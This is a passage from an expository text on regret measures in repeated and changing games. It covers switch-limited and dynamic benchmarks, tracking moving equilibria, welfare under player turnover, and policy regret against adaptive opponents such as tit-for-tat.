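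No algorithm can keep best-response regret sublinear against an arbitrary opponent, so $C$ must be limited. Suppose the column player tosses a fair coin in every round of matching pennies. Every learner then has an expected payoff of 0. If the game is divided into $C+1$ equal blocks and the benchmark plays the better side in each, it earns about $0.8\sqrt{T/(C+1)}$ per block, or $0.8\sqrt{(C+1)T}$ in total. This total is sublinear if $C$ is, but if the benchmark can change in 1% of the rounds, the learner's regret is about $0.08T$. Crippa and colleagues prove that, in general, a strategy can meet the benchmark against all opponents if $C$ grows sublinearly. If $C$ grows in proportion to $T$, a strategy can do so only when one action is a best reply to everything the others might do.

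A simple way to meet the benchmark is to restart a static algorithm regularly. Suppose the learner runs Hedge in blocks of $\Delta$ rounds and forgets everything at the end of each block. If the benchmark does not change during a block, the learner's regret in that block is at most $\sqrt{2\Delta\ln m}$, where $m$ is the number of actions. If it does change, the learner loses at most $2\Delta$, and this happens in at most $C$ blocks. Therefore

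$$R_C(T)\;\le\;T\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{\Delta}}+2C\Delta.$$

Short blocks leave too little time to learn, while long blocks add more regret when the benchmark changes. The block length that best balances these effects gives regret of order $T^{2/3}C^{1/3}$ over $T$ rounds with $C$ changes. With two actions, a million rounds and 10 changes, the best block length is about 950 rounds and the regret bound is 57,000, or 0.057 per round.

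In 1998, Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth introduced an algorithm that, after every update, divides a small share of the total weight equally among all the actions. This prevents any action's weight from becoming so small that it needs thousands of rounds to recover, as happened with Optimistic Hedge in the two-by-two game with $\delta=0.01$. Sharing reduces the regret to order $\sqrt{CT}$, up to logarithms, and no algorithm can achieve a smaller order against the coin-tossing opponent.

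Another measure, *adaptive regret*, does not require choosing $C$. It compares the learner with the best fixed action in every interval of the game. Xu and Zhao note that an algorithm with low adaptive regret also has low regret against switch-limited benchmarks. This is because a benchmark that switches $C$ times divides the game into $C+1$ intervals, each with its own fixed action.

Regret against a benchmark that changes at most $C$ times can be much smaller in self-play. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that if all players of a fixed game use the optimistic gradient method, their regrets add up to at most order $C+1$, even if the payoffs do not sum to zero. Each player's regret over $T$ rounds is at most of order $(C+1)^{3/4}T^{1/4}$. With 10 changes in a million rounds, that expression is about 190, while $\sqrt{CT}$ is about 3,200. They leave open whether each player's regret can also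 be reduced to order $C+1$.

### Limiting the amount of change

Counting changes is a crude approach if payoffs drift a little in every round. In 2015 Omar Besbes, Yonatan Gur and Assaf Zeevi studied a single decision-maker whose expected payoffs may change in every round, within a *variation budget*. If $g_t(a)$ is the expected payoff of action $a$ in round $t$, the budget $B$ limits the total change:

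$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max_a\lvert g_{t+1}(a)-g_t(a)\rvert\le B.$$

If the budget is sublinear, a learner can also use restarts to approach the payoff of playing the best action in every round. If the payoffs in a block change by $b$ in total, the action that is best in one round of the block is within $2b$ of the best in any other round. Adding up the blocks gives the earlier bound with $B$ in place of $C$, now for best-response regret. If the budget grows in proportion to $T$, the payoffs can follow the coin tosses above, and no such guarantee is possible.

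In a game, $g_t(a)=u_t(a,y_t)$, so the budget limits changes in the opponent's strategy as well as in the payoff table. An opponent in matching pennies who moves gradually from always showing heads to always showing tails changes strategy in every round but uses a budget of only 2. An opponent who keeps tossing a fair coin uses no budget, provided the benchmark is the best reply to the coin's probabilities rather than to the outcome of each toss.

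### Stricter benchmarks, same long-run play

A switch-limited benchmark is harder to meet than the best fixed action, but in a fixed game, players who all meet it do not necessarily reach better outcomes. The main theorem of Crippa and colleagues shows that, for every sublinear limit $C$ and every coarse correlated equilibrium, there are strategies that meet the benchmark against all opponents and whose joint record, when everyone uses them, comes arbitrarily close to that equilibrium. No outcome outside the set of coarse correlated equilibria is possible, because these strategies also have sublinear static regret.

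The proof constructs the strategies in three parts.

1. The players agree in advance on a repeating schedule of $k$ rounds in which each joint action appears as often as the equilibrium requires.
2. After each round, every player compares its payoff with what it would have earned if the others had kept to the schedule.
3. A player who notices a deviation switches permanently to an algorithm that meets the benchmark against any opponent.

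If a player deviates, the algorithm in the last step provides the guarantee. If nobody does, a benchmark with at most $C$ changes plays one fixed action against the equilibrium frequencies in each complete cycle without a change, so by the definition of a coarse correlated equilibrium it cannot beat the schedule there. There are at most $C+1$ other cycles, and the benchmark gains at most $2k$ in each, so the regret is at most $2k(C+1)$, which is sublinear.

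The stricter benchmark rules out little in the game with actions A, B, A⁻ and B⁻. Two players who alternate between A⁻ and B⁻ earn 0.9 per round, although both actions are strictly dominated. A benchmark with $C$ changes matches the other player's letter in at most $(T+C+1)/2$ rounds, so it earns more than $0.9T$ only if it changes in at least about 80% of the rounds.

Worst-case welfare does not improve either. In the pricing game, a seller who always charges 2 earns at least 7, so the sellers' total is at least 14 in every coarse correlated equilibrium. The total is exactly 14 if both sellers always charge 2, and 24 if both always charge 4. The ratio of the best total to the worst, known as the price of anarchy, is therefore 24/14, or about 1.7, for every sublinear $C$.

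The theorem describes what can happen, and its strategies need perfect coordination because one wrong move permanently ends the schedule. Crippa and colleagues leave open what happens with noisy payoffs or with particular algorithms, which may well avoid the bad outcomes as Hedge avoids A⁻ and B⁻. The result changes sharply at the other end of the scale, where players who all had sublinear best-response regret would be close to a Nash equilibrium in most rounds.

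### When the game itself changes

Stricter benchmarks make a difference once the payoffs change. *Equilibria under Dynamic Benchmark Consistency in Non-Stationary Multi-Agent Systems* (Crippa, Gur and Light, 2025) considers two sellers who each charge 1 or 2 over a season. Halfway through, customers become more sensitive to price. The paper's demand formula gives these revenues per customer.

| Own price | Rival's price | First half | Second half |
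|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

Whatever the rival does, charging 2 is better in the first half and charging 1 is better in the second. In each half, the only coarse correlated equilibrium is for both sellers to charge the better price.

Crippa and colleagues simulated two sellers who both use Exp3, a version of Hedge for bandit feedback. The sellers learned to charge 2 in the first half but did not move to 1 in the second. The table shows why. While both charge 2, that price builds up a lead of about 0.30 per round in the first half but loses only about 0.014 per round in the second, so losing the lead would take about 20 times as long as building it. With Exp3.S, which adds weight sharing, the sellers found the equilibrium in each half.

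In the second half, the sellers earn 0.47 each if both follow the equilibrium and charge 1, but 0.77 each if both stay at 2. Staying at 2 all season also gives them no static regret, because always charging 1 against a rival who stays at 2 would have earned less. Low dynamic regret makes play easier to predict and keeps prices lower for customers, but two sellers who both achieve it can earn less than two who do not.

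Crippa and colleagues measure how well players follow a changing game by dividing it into stretches with constant payoffs. For each stretch, they multiply the distance between the joint record of play and the set of coarse correlated equilibria by the length of the stretch, then add up the results. This tracking error depends on the joint record of whole stretches, whereas that of Zhang and colleagues depends on the strategies in each round.

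If every player always has one action that is best whatever the others do, as in the example, the tracking error is sublinear whenever all players meet a benchmark that changes at least as many times as the game does, but still a sublinear number of times. This condition is also close to necessary. If one player's algorithm fails against a benchmark that changes as many times as that player's payoffs do, the tracking error grows in proportion to $T$ for some sequence of games, even if all the others reply perfectly.

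Other games require an extra condition, because a player could beat the benchmark in one stretch and fall far short in the next, with the two cancelling in the total. Crippa and colleagues add up the static regrets of the stretches, counting any negative one as zero. If this sum is sublinear for every player, and the number of changes in the game is also sublinear, then so is the tracking error. Restarted algorithms and Exp3.S satisfy the condition when suitably tuned. *Internal regret* compares a player's payoff with what it would have earned by replacing one of its actions with another every time it played that action. It requires no extra condition because it is never negative, since replacing an action with itself changes nothing. Players who keep their internal regret low against a changing benchmark follow the sets of correlated equilibria.

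### The value of the summed game

Equilibrium-value regret also needs a benchmark for games that change. Cardoso, Abernethy and colleagues (2019), in *Competing Against Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games with Evolving Payoffs*, proposed adding up the payoff tables of all rounds and using the value of the resulting game:

$$\Bigl\lvert\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(x_t,y_t)-\max_x\min_y\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(x,y)\Bigr\rvert.$$

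In a fixed game this equals the sum of the round-by-round values, but in a changing game the two can differ widely. Zhang and colleagues show this with a two-phase game. The table lists the amounts the row player pays the column player, and the last two columns give totals over all $T$ rounds.

| | Left, first half | Right, first half | Left, second half | Right, second half | Left, summed | Right, summed |
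|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | $T$ | $-T$ |
| Bottom | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

In the first half, the players play matching pennies, which has a value of 0. In the second half, the column player chooses Left and receives 1 per round whatever the row player does. If both players play the equilibrium of every round, the column player therefore receives a total of $T/2$ on average. The summed game has a value of 0, because the row player can hold the column player to 0 by always playing Bottom, and the column player can guarantee 0 by always playing Left. Playing each round's equilibrium therefore gives a regret of $T/2$ against the value of the summed game and 0 against the round-by-round values.

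The players can reach the summed value by choosing Bottom and Left in all $T$ rounds. The column player then loses every round of matching pennies in the first half, although Right would have won them all, and recovers its losses in the second half. Players who do not know the later games in advance have no reason to play this way.

Cardoso and colleagues use the same game to prove that no algorithm can always keep the regret against the summed value and both players' static regrets sublinear at once. We can reconstruct the conflict by comparing two possible futures.

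- Suppose all payoffs are 0 in the second half. Both static regrets then come from the first half alone. If they are sublinear, the players' average strategies there must be close to the equilibrium of matching pennies, so the row player plays Top about half of the time.
- Suppose instead that the second half is as in the table. Sublinear regret against the summed value means that the column player receives about 0 in total. Always playing Left would have earned it $T/2$ in the second half, plus whatever Left earned in the first. If its static regret is sublinear, Left must have lost about $T/2$ in the first half. This requires the row player to have played Bottom nearly all the time.

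During the first half, the players cannot tell which of the two futures will follow, so the row player cannot both match the summed benchmark and keep static regret low. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the summed benchmark makes sense only if one central algorithm controls both players. In that setting, Cardoso and colleagues achieve regret of order $\sqrt T$. The benchmark of round-by-round values does not conflict with low static regret, and Zhang and colleagues give an algorithm that does well on both.

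### An algorithm for changing zero-sum games

If the payoffs change wildly, as they did when a coin toss decided which row was better, a player can't achieve even the round-by-round values. Zhang and colleagues therefore state their guarantees in terms of how much the game changes, which they measure in three ways. The table gives all three measures for the two-phase game and for matching pennies with a stake that alternates between 1 and 0.5.

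| Measure | What it adds up | Two-phase game | Alternating stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $P$ | distance that the equilibrium strategies move between rounds | 1 | 0 |
| $V$ | square of the largest change in any payoff between rounds | 4 | about $T/4$ |
| $W$ | largest difference between a payoff and its average over all rounds | $T$ | $T/4$ |

If a round has several equilibria, $P$ uses the ones that minimize the total distance. All three measures are 0 in a fixed game and can grow in proportion to $T$. One measure is not enough because, in the two examples, a single large change makes $W$ grow with $T$, while changes in stake increase $V$ and $W$ without moving the equilibrium.

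In a steady game, the players do best with the largest step size that the analysis allows. When the payoffs change a lot, smaller steps work better, unless the equilibrium also moves a lot. The players do not know $P$, $V$ or $W$ in advance, and the best step size also depends on which regret they care about. The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues therefore has two layers.

1. Each player runs several copies of an optimistic algorithm, with a step size that doubles from one copy to the next. For a million rounds, 10 copies are enough.
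2. The player also runs one dummy algorithm per action, which always plays that action. The dummies are there to help control the equilibrium gap.
3. A top layer, itself a version of the optimistic gradient method, gives each of these algorithms a weight. The player plays the weighted average of their strategies.
4. After the round, all the copies learn what each action would have earned, and the top layer updates the weights. It favours algorithms that did well, with a penalty for those whose strategies moved a lot.

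The cancellation that keeps regret low in self-play depends on strategies changing little from round to round. Mixing several algorithms breaks this cancellation because the mixed strategy can change when the weights change, so the penalty is added to restore it.

A player who uses the algorithm has static regret of order $\sqrt T$ against any opponent and any sequence of games. If both players use it, the following bounds hold at the same time, up to constants and logarithms. Here $Q=V+\min\{P,W\}$, and the last column gives the values of the formulas for the two-phase game with a million rounds.

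| Measure | Bound | Fixed game | Two-phase game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static regret of each player | $\sqrt{1+Q}$ | 1 | 2.4 |
| Equilibrium-value regret, in absolute value | $\min\{\sqrt{(1+V)(1+P)}+P,\;1+W\}$ | 1 | 4.2 |
| Total equilibrium gap | $\min\{T^{3/4}(1+Q)^{1/4},\;\sqrt{T(1+Q^{3/2}+PQ)}\}$ | $\sqrt T$ | 4,100 |

With alternating stakes, the bounds for static regret and equilibrium-value regret are both about 500 after a million rounds. The bound on the total gap grows in proportion to $T$, so it is useless. Zhang and colleagues do not know whether their bounds are the best possible.

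### A path of approximate equilibria

A weakness of $P$ is that a tiny change in the payoffs can move the equilibrium a long way. Suppose row A earns the learner 0.000001 more than row B in odd rounds and 0.000001 less in even rounds, whatever the opponent does. The learner's equilibrium strategy then switches rows every round, so $P$ grows by 2 each time. But a learner who always plays row A earns at most 0.000001 less per round than one who always plays the better row.

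Anagnostides and colleagues avoid this by letting the path run through approximate equilibria. They choose a sequence of strategy pairs $z_1^*,\dots,z_T^*$, where $z_t^*$ is an $\varepsilon_t$-approximate equilibrium of round $t$, and take the smallest possible value of

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\lVert z_{t+1}^*-z_t^*\rVert_2+K\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t,$$

where $K$ is a constant. A path can thus save on movement by accepting some inaccuracy. This measure, which we can write $P'$, is never larger than the corresponding sum for exact equilibria. It can be as close to 0 as we like while that sum is at least $T/2$. In the example with rows A and B, staying on row A for a million rounds costs only about $K/2$.

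If both players use the optimistic gradient method with a fixed step size, the sum of the squared gaps is at most of order $1+P'+V$. The proof follows the one for fixed games, but with a benchmark that changes over time.

1. In each round, the learner's equilibrium strategy earns at least the game value against the opponent's actual strategy, and the opponent's equilibrium strategy holds the learner's actual strategy to at most the value. The players' regrets against these strategies therefore cannot add up to a negative number, and with approximate equilibria the sum can be only slightly negative.
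2. An inequality from Zhang and colleagues extends the one by Syrgkanis and colleagues to changing benchmarks. It limits the same regrets by the length of the benchmark's path plus the changes in payoffs, minus the players' own squared movements.
3. Together these limit how far the players can move, and therefore the gaps, as in a fixed game.

The total gap is then at most of order $\sqrt{T(1+P'+V)}$, and so is each player's best-response regret. If $P$ and $V$ are both about $\sqrt T$, this bound is of order $T^{3/4}$, while the best bound for the two-layer algorithm is of order $T^{7/8}$. After a million rounds, the two expressions are about 32,000 and 178,000. The smaller bound is for an optimistic gradient method with a fixed step size, which has no good guarantee against an arbitrary opponent.

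Optimistic methods also rely on the next round being similar to the last. In 2023 Yi Feng and colleagues found changing zero-sum games in which the extragradient method converges and the optimistic gradient method does not. Players in those games could choose any numbers as strategies, and Anagnostides and colleagues say it is an open question whether the same can happen when strategies are probabilities.

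These results are useful for people who have to solve many similar games, such as poker with different amounts of chips. The players can carry their strategies over from one game to the next, and the method does not need to know when a new game begins. Anagnostides and colleagues also treat two kinds of games that are not zero-sum:

- In changing potential games, plain gradient descent keeps the sum of the squared gaps below a constant plus the total amount by which the potential can drop when the game changes. Each step climbs the potential, and a drop lets the players climb the same height again. Changes that raise the potential everywhere add nothing.
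- In general games, the players can follow a changing correlated equilibrium if the mediator who recommends actions is a learner too. The bound then depends on how far the correlated equilibria move.

### Following a moving equilibrium

Strongly monotone games allow the strongest tracking results, because their curved payoffs pull the players towards the equilibrium in every round. We can see this in the game in which two players choose numbers between −1 and 1. Let the equilibrium of round $t$ be $(a_t,b_t)$, so that the row player wins

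$$u_t(x,y)=(x-a_t)(y-b_t)-\tfrac12(x-a_t)^2+\tfrac12(y-b_t)^2.$$

If both players take gradient steps of size 1/2, each step multiplies their joint distance from the current equilibrium by at most $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71. If the equilibrium then moves by 0.01 each round, the new distance is at most 0.71 times the old one plus 0.01, so the distance eventually settles at about 0.034 or less. Summed over the whole game, the distances are at most about 3.4 times the initial distance plus the equilibrium's total movement. The average distance therefore goes to zero if that total movement grows sublinearly with the number of rounds.

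Duvocelle and colleagues prove results of this kind for any number of players who use mirror descent and see only noisy payoff gradients. The noise makes it harder to choose a step size, because larger steps follow the moving equilibrium faster but average out less of the noise. They show that with suitable step sizes, the average distance from the equilibrium still goes to zero if the games change slowly enough. If the games settle down to a strictly monotone limit, meaning that the product in the monotonicity condition is positive for any two different strategies, play converges to the limit's equilibrium with probability 1. Both results also hold for players who see only their own payoffs, but the rates are slower.

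Strong monotonicity also improves the bounds for the optimistic gradient method in two-player zero-sum games, as long as each game lasts enough rounds before the next begins. Anagnostides and colleagues can then replace the distances in $P$ with their squares. If the equilibrium moves 100 times by 0.1 each time, the distances add up to 10, but their squares add up to only 1.

### Welfare when players come and go

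The set of players may also change, as when drivers join and leave a road network or advertisers enter and leave an auction. Duvocelle and colleagues model this as a game with a fixed list of players, in which absent players receive a payoff of 0 and do not affect the other players' payoffs. Each arrival or departure then changes the game.

Welfare guarantees for such games build on Tim Roughgarden's notion of a *smooth* game. Let $W(a)$ be the welfare of a joint action $a$, which is at least the sum of the players' payoffs. The game is $(\lambda,\mu)$-smooth if, for all joint actions $a$ and $a'$,

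$$\sum_iu_i(a_i',a_{-i})\;\ge\;\lambda W(a')-\mu W(a).$$

Let $a'$ be the joint action with the highest welfare. A player with low static regret earns almost as much as if it had always played its part $a_i'$. Summing over players and rounds and applying the inequality gives an average welfare of at least $\lambda/(1+\mu)$ times the highest possible, minus the average regrets. With $\lambda=\mu=1$, the players reach at least half of the optimum, minus the same regret term.

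The argument breaks down when the best joint action changes, because no player's fixed action is part of it in every round. In their 2025 paper, Crippa and colleagues repair it with switch-limited benchmarks. Let $\beta(C)$ be the share of the optimal welfare that a planner could reach if each player could change action at most $C$ times. Players with sublinear regret against the corresponding benchmark then reach at least about

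$$\frac{\lambda\,\beta(C)}{1+\mu}$$

of the optimum. Suppose the best joint action changes halfway through, and each is worthless in the other half. Without a change, the planner reaches half of the optimum, so with $\lambda=\mu=1$ the players' guarantee is a quarter. With one change it is a half. This differs from fixed games, where a stricter benchmark does not improve the worst case at all.

In 2016, Thodoris Lykouris, Vasilis Syrgkanis and Éva Tardos studied games in which each player has a fixed probability, in every round, of being replaced by a new player with different payoffs. With 1,000 drivers and a replacement probability of 1/1,000, one new driver arrives per round on average. If every arrival changed the best route for everybody, each driver's benchmark would have to change in most rounds, and no algorithm could track it.

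Lykouris and colleagues solve this by comparing the players with outcomes that are nearly optimal but more stable. Many games have such outcomes, in which an arrival changes the parts of only a few players. If each arrival changes five drivers' parts, each driver's part changes about once in 200 rounds. A regret of order $\sqrt{CT}$ is still proportional to $T$, but it is only about 0.07 per round, so it weakens the welfare guarantee only slightly. Lykouris and colleagues show that players with low adaptive regret achieve high welfare despite frequent turnover, and that in large markets they come close to the optimum.

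## Opponents who react to what the learner does

Static regret and best-response regret compare the learner's payoff with what other strategies would have earned against the same actions by the other players. The comparison is sound if those players ignore the learner. If they react to the learner, playing differently would also have changed their actions.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how much this can matter. In this symmetric game, two players each cooperate or defect, and the table lists the learner's payoff.

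| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Learner cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Learner defects | 5 | 1 |

Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does, so in the only equilibrium both players defect and earn 1 each. Now suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the learner's previous action.

A learner who always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a total of $T+4$. The opponent cooperates once and then defects, and defecting is the best reply every time, so the learner has no static regret or best-response regret. It also earns slightly more than the equilibrium payoff of 1 per round. But if it had always cooperated, the opponent would have too, and the learner would have earned $3T$. Over 100 rounds, that is 300 instead of 104.

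Any algorithm with low static regret, including Hedge, would make the same mistake. Against a fixed list of opposing actions, the learner earns at least 1 less in a round by cooperating than by defecting, so a learner with static regret $R$ cooperates at most $R$ times. If $R$ is sublinear, tit-for-tat defects in almost every round and the learner earns about 1 per round.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, describe the static benchmark as a peculiar situation in which the opponent reacts to the learner's original actions while the learner secretly plays others. They point out that a learner can lower its regret under this benchmark either by earning more or by provoking replies that make every alternative look just as bad, as the constant defector does.

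### Policy regret

Their remedy is policy regret, which lets the opponent react to the benchmark too. If $y_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})$ is the opponent's action in round $t$ after the learner has played $a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}$, then

$$R_{\text{policy}}(T)=\max_a\sum_{t=1}^{T}u\bigl(a,\,y_t(a,\dots,a)\bigr)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u\bigl(a_t,\,y_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})\bigr).$$

If the learner or the opponent randomizes, the payoffs are expected values. Against an opponent who ignores the learner, policy regret equals static regret. Against tit-for-tat the two point in opposite directions:

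| | Always defect | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Total payoff | $T+4$ | $3T$ |
| Static regret | 0 | $2T$ |
| Best-response regret | 0 | $2T$ |
| Equilibrium-value regret | −4 | $-2T$ |
| Policy regret | $2T-4$ | 0 |

Equilibrium-value regret ranks the two learners correctly because its benchmark does not depend on the opponent's actions. But it gives the defector a good score even though the defector could have earned three times as much.

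No algorithm can keep policy regret sublinear against every opponent. Suppose a learner with two actions, A and B, is at least as likely to open with A as with B. The opponent sets the payoff of both actions in every later round to 0 if the learner opened with A, and to 1 if it opened with B. The learner cannot undo a bad opening, so its expected policy regret is at least $(T-1)/2$. Its static regret is 0, because A and B have the same payoff in every round.

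Opponents can also harm specific algorithms without permanently punishing the learner's first move. Arora, Dekel and Tewari consider an opponent who copies Exp3's calculations and sets the loss of each action to the probability that Exp3 currently gives it. With ten actions, Exp3 ends up choosing uniformly at random and losing 0.1 per round. A learner who kept to one action would have lost almost nothing per round in the long run.

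The learner can do better if the opponent remembers only the learner's last $m$ actions. Tit-for-tat has $m=1$, and so does an environment that penalizes switching actions. The learner can then adapt any algorithm with low static regret as follows.

1. Divide the game into blocks of $\tau$ rounds, with $\tau$ larger than $m$.
2. At the start of each block, let the algorithm choose an action, and play it for the whole block.
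3. At the end of the block, tell the algorithm only the average payoff of the block, as if it had been a single round.

After the first $m$ rounds of a block, the opponent's memory contains only the current action, so the learner sees what that action earns once the opponent has adjusted to it. With payoffs between 0 and 1, and an algorithm whose static regret over $J$ rounds is at most $R(J)$, the result is

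$$R_{\text{policy}}(T)\;\le\;\tau R(T/\tau)+\frac{mT}{\tau}+\tau.$$

The middle term accounts for the rounds in which the opponent is still reacting to the previous block. With Exp3 and the best block length, the bound is of order $T^{2/3}$. For two actions, $m=1$ and a million rounds, the blocks are about 47 rounds long and the bound is about 42,700, or 0.043 per round. In the prisoner's dilemma, where payoffs go up to 5, the bound is about 0.21 per round, compared with the 2 per round that the constant defector forgoes. In 2014 Ofer Dekel and colleagues proved that with bandit feedback no algorithm can improve on the order $T^{2/3}$, even if the opponent only penalizes the learner for switching actions.

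### Two learners who adjust slowly

A learner facing tit-for-tat cannot keep both policy regret and static regret low. To have low policy regret it must earn nearly $3T$, which means cooperating in almost every round, and its static regret is then about $2T$. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, prove that such conflicts arise with opponents of any fixed memory of at least two rounds. In their example, a learner who has just played action 1 twice earns 1/2 for playing 1 again and 1 for switching to action 0. In every other situation it earns 0. Always playing 1 is the best constant choice and earns 1/2 per round, but its static regret is about $T/2$, since switching to 0 in any single round would have earned more. A learner who repeats the sequence 1, 1, 0 has no static regret but earns only 1/3 per round.

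Arora and colleagues argue that opponents who want to earn something themselves rarely behave like this. They consider two players who both use *stable* algorithms, meaning that changing the last $m$ actions the algorithm has seen barely changes its strategies. Hedge is stable because, with a step size of order $1/\sqrt T$, each action it sees shifts its probabilities by at most about $1/\sqrt T$. Changing $m$ actions therefore shifts them by at most about $m/\sqrt T$ in each round, which adds up to about $m\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds. If both players use Hedge, each player's policy regret exceeds its static regret by at most an amount of order $m\sqrt T$, and both regrets are sublinear.

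This result uses a modified definition of policy regret. In each round, the benchmark changes only the learner's last $m$ actions and keeps the earlier ones. The definition therefore captures an opponent's quick reactions but not reactions that build up over hundreds of rounds, as Hedge's do.

Players with low policy regret converge to a *policy equilibrium*. This is like a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player gains by deviating if the others carry on as before, except that it accounts for how the others would react to the deviation. In the simplest version, it is a probability distribution over pairs of reaction rules, one for each player, that map the other player's last action to the player's own next action. Drawing a pair of rules in every round produces a chain of joint actions, which has at least one long-run distribution. The distribution over rules is a policy equilibrium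 if, in some such long-run distribution, neither player would earn more by switching to a constant action, given how the other's rule responds to that action.

For example, two players who both use tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma can cooperate forever and earn 3 each. If one switched to constant defection, the other would defect in response, and the deviator would earn 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore a policy equilibrium, even though the only coarse correlated equilibrium is for both players to defect. Arora and colleagues prove that every coarse correlated equilibrium can arise from a policy equilibrium, and that players with sublinear policy regret approach the set of policy equilibria. This larger set includes better outcomes, such as mutual cooperation. Arora and colleagues leave open whether it also includes outcomes worse than those of the coarse correlated equilibria, as well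 as the case of three or more players.

### Repeated Policy Regret

In the definitions above, the benchmark repeats one action, so it cannot use tit-for-tat or any other rule that responds to the opponent. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* removes this restriction. A strategy is now a rule that assigns probabilities to actions after every possible history of play. Let $J(\pi;\rho)$ be the learner's total expected payoff if it uses the rules $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_T$ and the opponents use $\rho_1,\dots,\rho_T$. Repeated Policy Regret is

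$$\max_{\pi'\in\mathcal C}J(\pi';\rho)-J(\pi;\rho).$$

The opponents keep their rules, but their actions change with the history. The benchmark $\pi'$ may react to the history and change from round to round, within a permitted set $\mathcal C$, so Repeated Policy Regret is a dynamic regret that also accounts for the opponents' reactions. When both players use tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each has a static regret of $2T$ but a Repeated Policy Regret of only 2, because the best deviation is to defect in the last round, when the opponent can no longer respond.

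The set $\mathcal C$ and the opponents both need restrictions, because the regret otherwise grows in proportion to $T$ in the worst case. The paper proves that three restrictions are necessary.

- The benchmark must change its rules slowly. Otherwise it could match every coin in matching pennies, as a best response does, and no learner can keep up with that.
- The benchmark must not remember everything. A benchmark with a perfect memory can work out the number of the current round from the length of the history, so a single unchanging rule could prescribe the right side of the coin for every round.
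- The opponents must not remember everything either. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma where a lone defector earns 4, the opponent opens with one of two signals. After one signal it copies the learner's first action, after the other it does the opposite, and then it repeats that choice forever. An opponent who knows the algorithm can choose the signal that makes it defect with probability at least one half. The learner then earns at most 2.5 per round, while a benchmark that opens correctly earns at least 3.

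The opponent in the last example only needs to remember the previous round, because its own last action preserves the information from earlier rounds. Limiting the opponent to a short memory is therefore not enough, so the paper assumes that the influence of older rounds fades. If two histories agree on the last $L$ rounds, the probabilities of any action in the next round can differ by a factor of at most $1/(1-\gamma^{L+1})$, for some $\gamma$ below 1.

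Even with these restrictions the problem is hard, because the payoff depends on products of the strategies in successive rounds and has many local optima. The paper offers three methods. The first assumes a routine that can optimize such functions. The second minimizes a local version of the regret, which changes the learner's rule in one round at a time and adds up the gains. The third minimizes the full regret if the opponents also change their rules slowly. It treats the last $M$ rounds as the state of a Markov game and chooses how often each state and action should occur, which makes the payoff linear in those frequencies.

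The conditions limit how strongly the opponents may react. For the local method, $\gamma$ can be at most 1/8 with two players. An opponent with two actions can then change its probability of cooperating by at most about 7 percentage points, for example from 47% to 53%, even between histories with nothing in common. Tit-for-tat, the strategy that motivates the new measure, changes this probability from 0 to 100%, so the guarantee does not cover it. The Markov-game method is more permissive, requiring only that players have a bounded memory and give every action some minimum probability. It allows, for example, an opponent who copies the learner's last action 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random.

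If all players have low Repeated Policy Regret over a stretch of rounds and then repeat their rules from that stretch forever, they are close to a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. After any history, no player can gain much from a deviation that changes slowly. The paper also reports an experiment with the stag hunt, in which two players earn 1 each if they hunt a stag together and 0.5 each if they both hunt hares. Both outcomes are equilibria of the one-shot game. In 10,000 runs from random starting points, players who minimized the local regret tended to reach the better one. This is encouraging, but in the stag hunt, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, nobody has a reason to leave the cooperative outcome.

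### Reactions in Markov games

Learning against reactions is harder still if each episode has several steps. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, let the opponent choose its policy for an episode after seeing the learner's policies up to and including that episode. With $S$ states, $A$ actions for the learner and $H$ steps, they obtain these results for policy regret over $T$ episodes:

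| Opponent | Policy regret in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Remembers everything | proportional to $T$ |
| Remembers a limited number of episodes | at least order $\sqrt{T(SA)^H}$ |
| Also reacts by the same rule throughout | at least order $\min\{T,A^{HS}\}$ |
| Also replies similarly to similar policies | order $\sqrt T$, times factors for the size of the game |

The bound for limited memory applies even to an opponent who ignores the learner. In that case it is a bound on static regret, like the one from the combination lock. A constant rule does not help enough because the opponent can still respond to each policy in an unrelated way, which forces the learner to try the policies one by one. With two actions, five states and four steps, there are $2^{20}$ deterministic policies, or about a million. If the opponent responds similarly to similar policies, the learner can also use each episode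 to learn about policies it has not tried.

If the opponent always chooses the reply that is worst for the learner, the best payoff the learner can get is the game value, so policy regret equals equilibrium-value regret. If the opponent always chooses the reply that is best for itself, the benchmark for policy regret is the payoff from committing first, known as the Stackelberg value.

### What commitment is worth

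The following game shows how far the Stackelberg value can be from the equilibrium payoff. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| D | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The row player always earns 1 more from U than from D, and the column player's best reply to U is Left, so the row player earns 1 in the only equilibrium. If the row player commits to D, the column player chooses Right and the row player earns 2. If the row player commits to an even mix of U and D, the column player earns 0.5 from either column, and the row player earns 2.5 if the column player chooses Right. A slightly higher probability of D makes Right strictly better for the column player, so the row player can get as close to 2.5 as it likes.

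A row player with low static regret plays U almost always, and never finds out that playing D in every round could earn more. Suppose it always plays U against a column player who uses Hedge. Under the 2012 definition, its policy regret is about $T$, because constant D would have led the column player to choose Right and earned the row player nearly 2 per round. Under the 2018 definition, its policy regret is 0, because switching to D for the last few rounds would have left the column player at Left.

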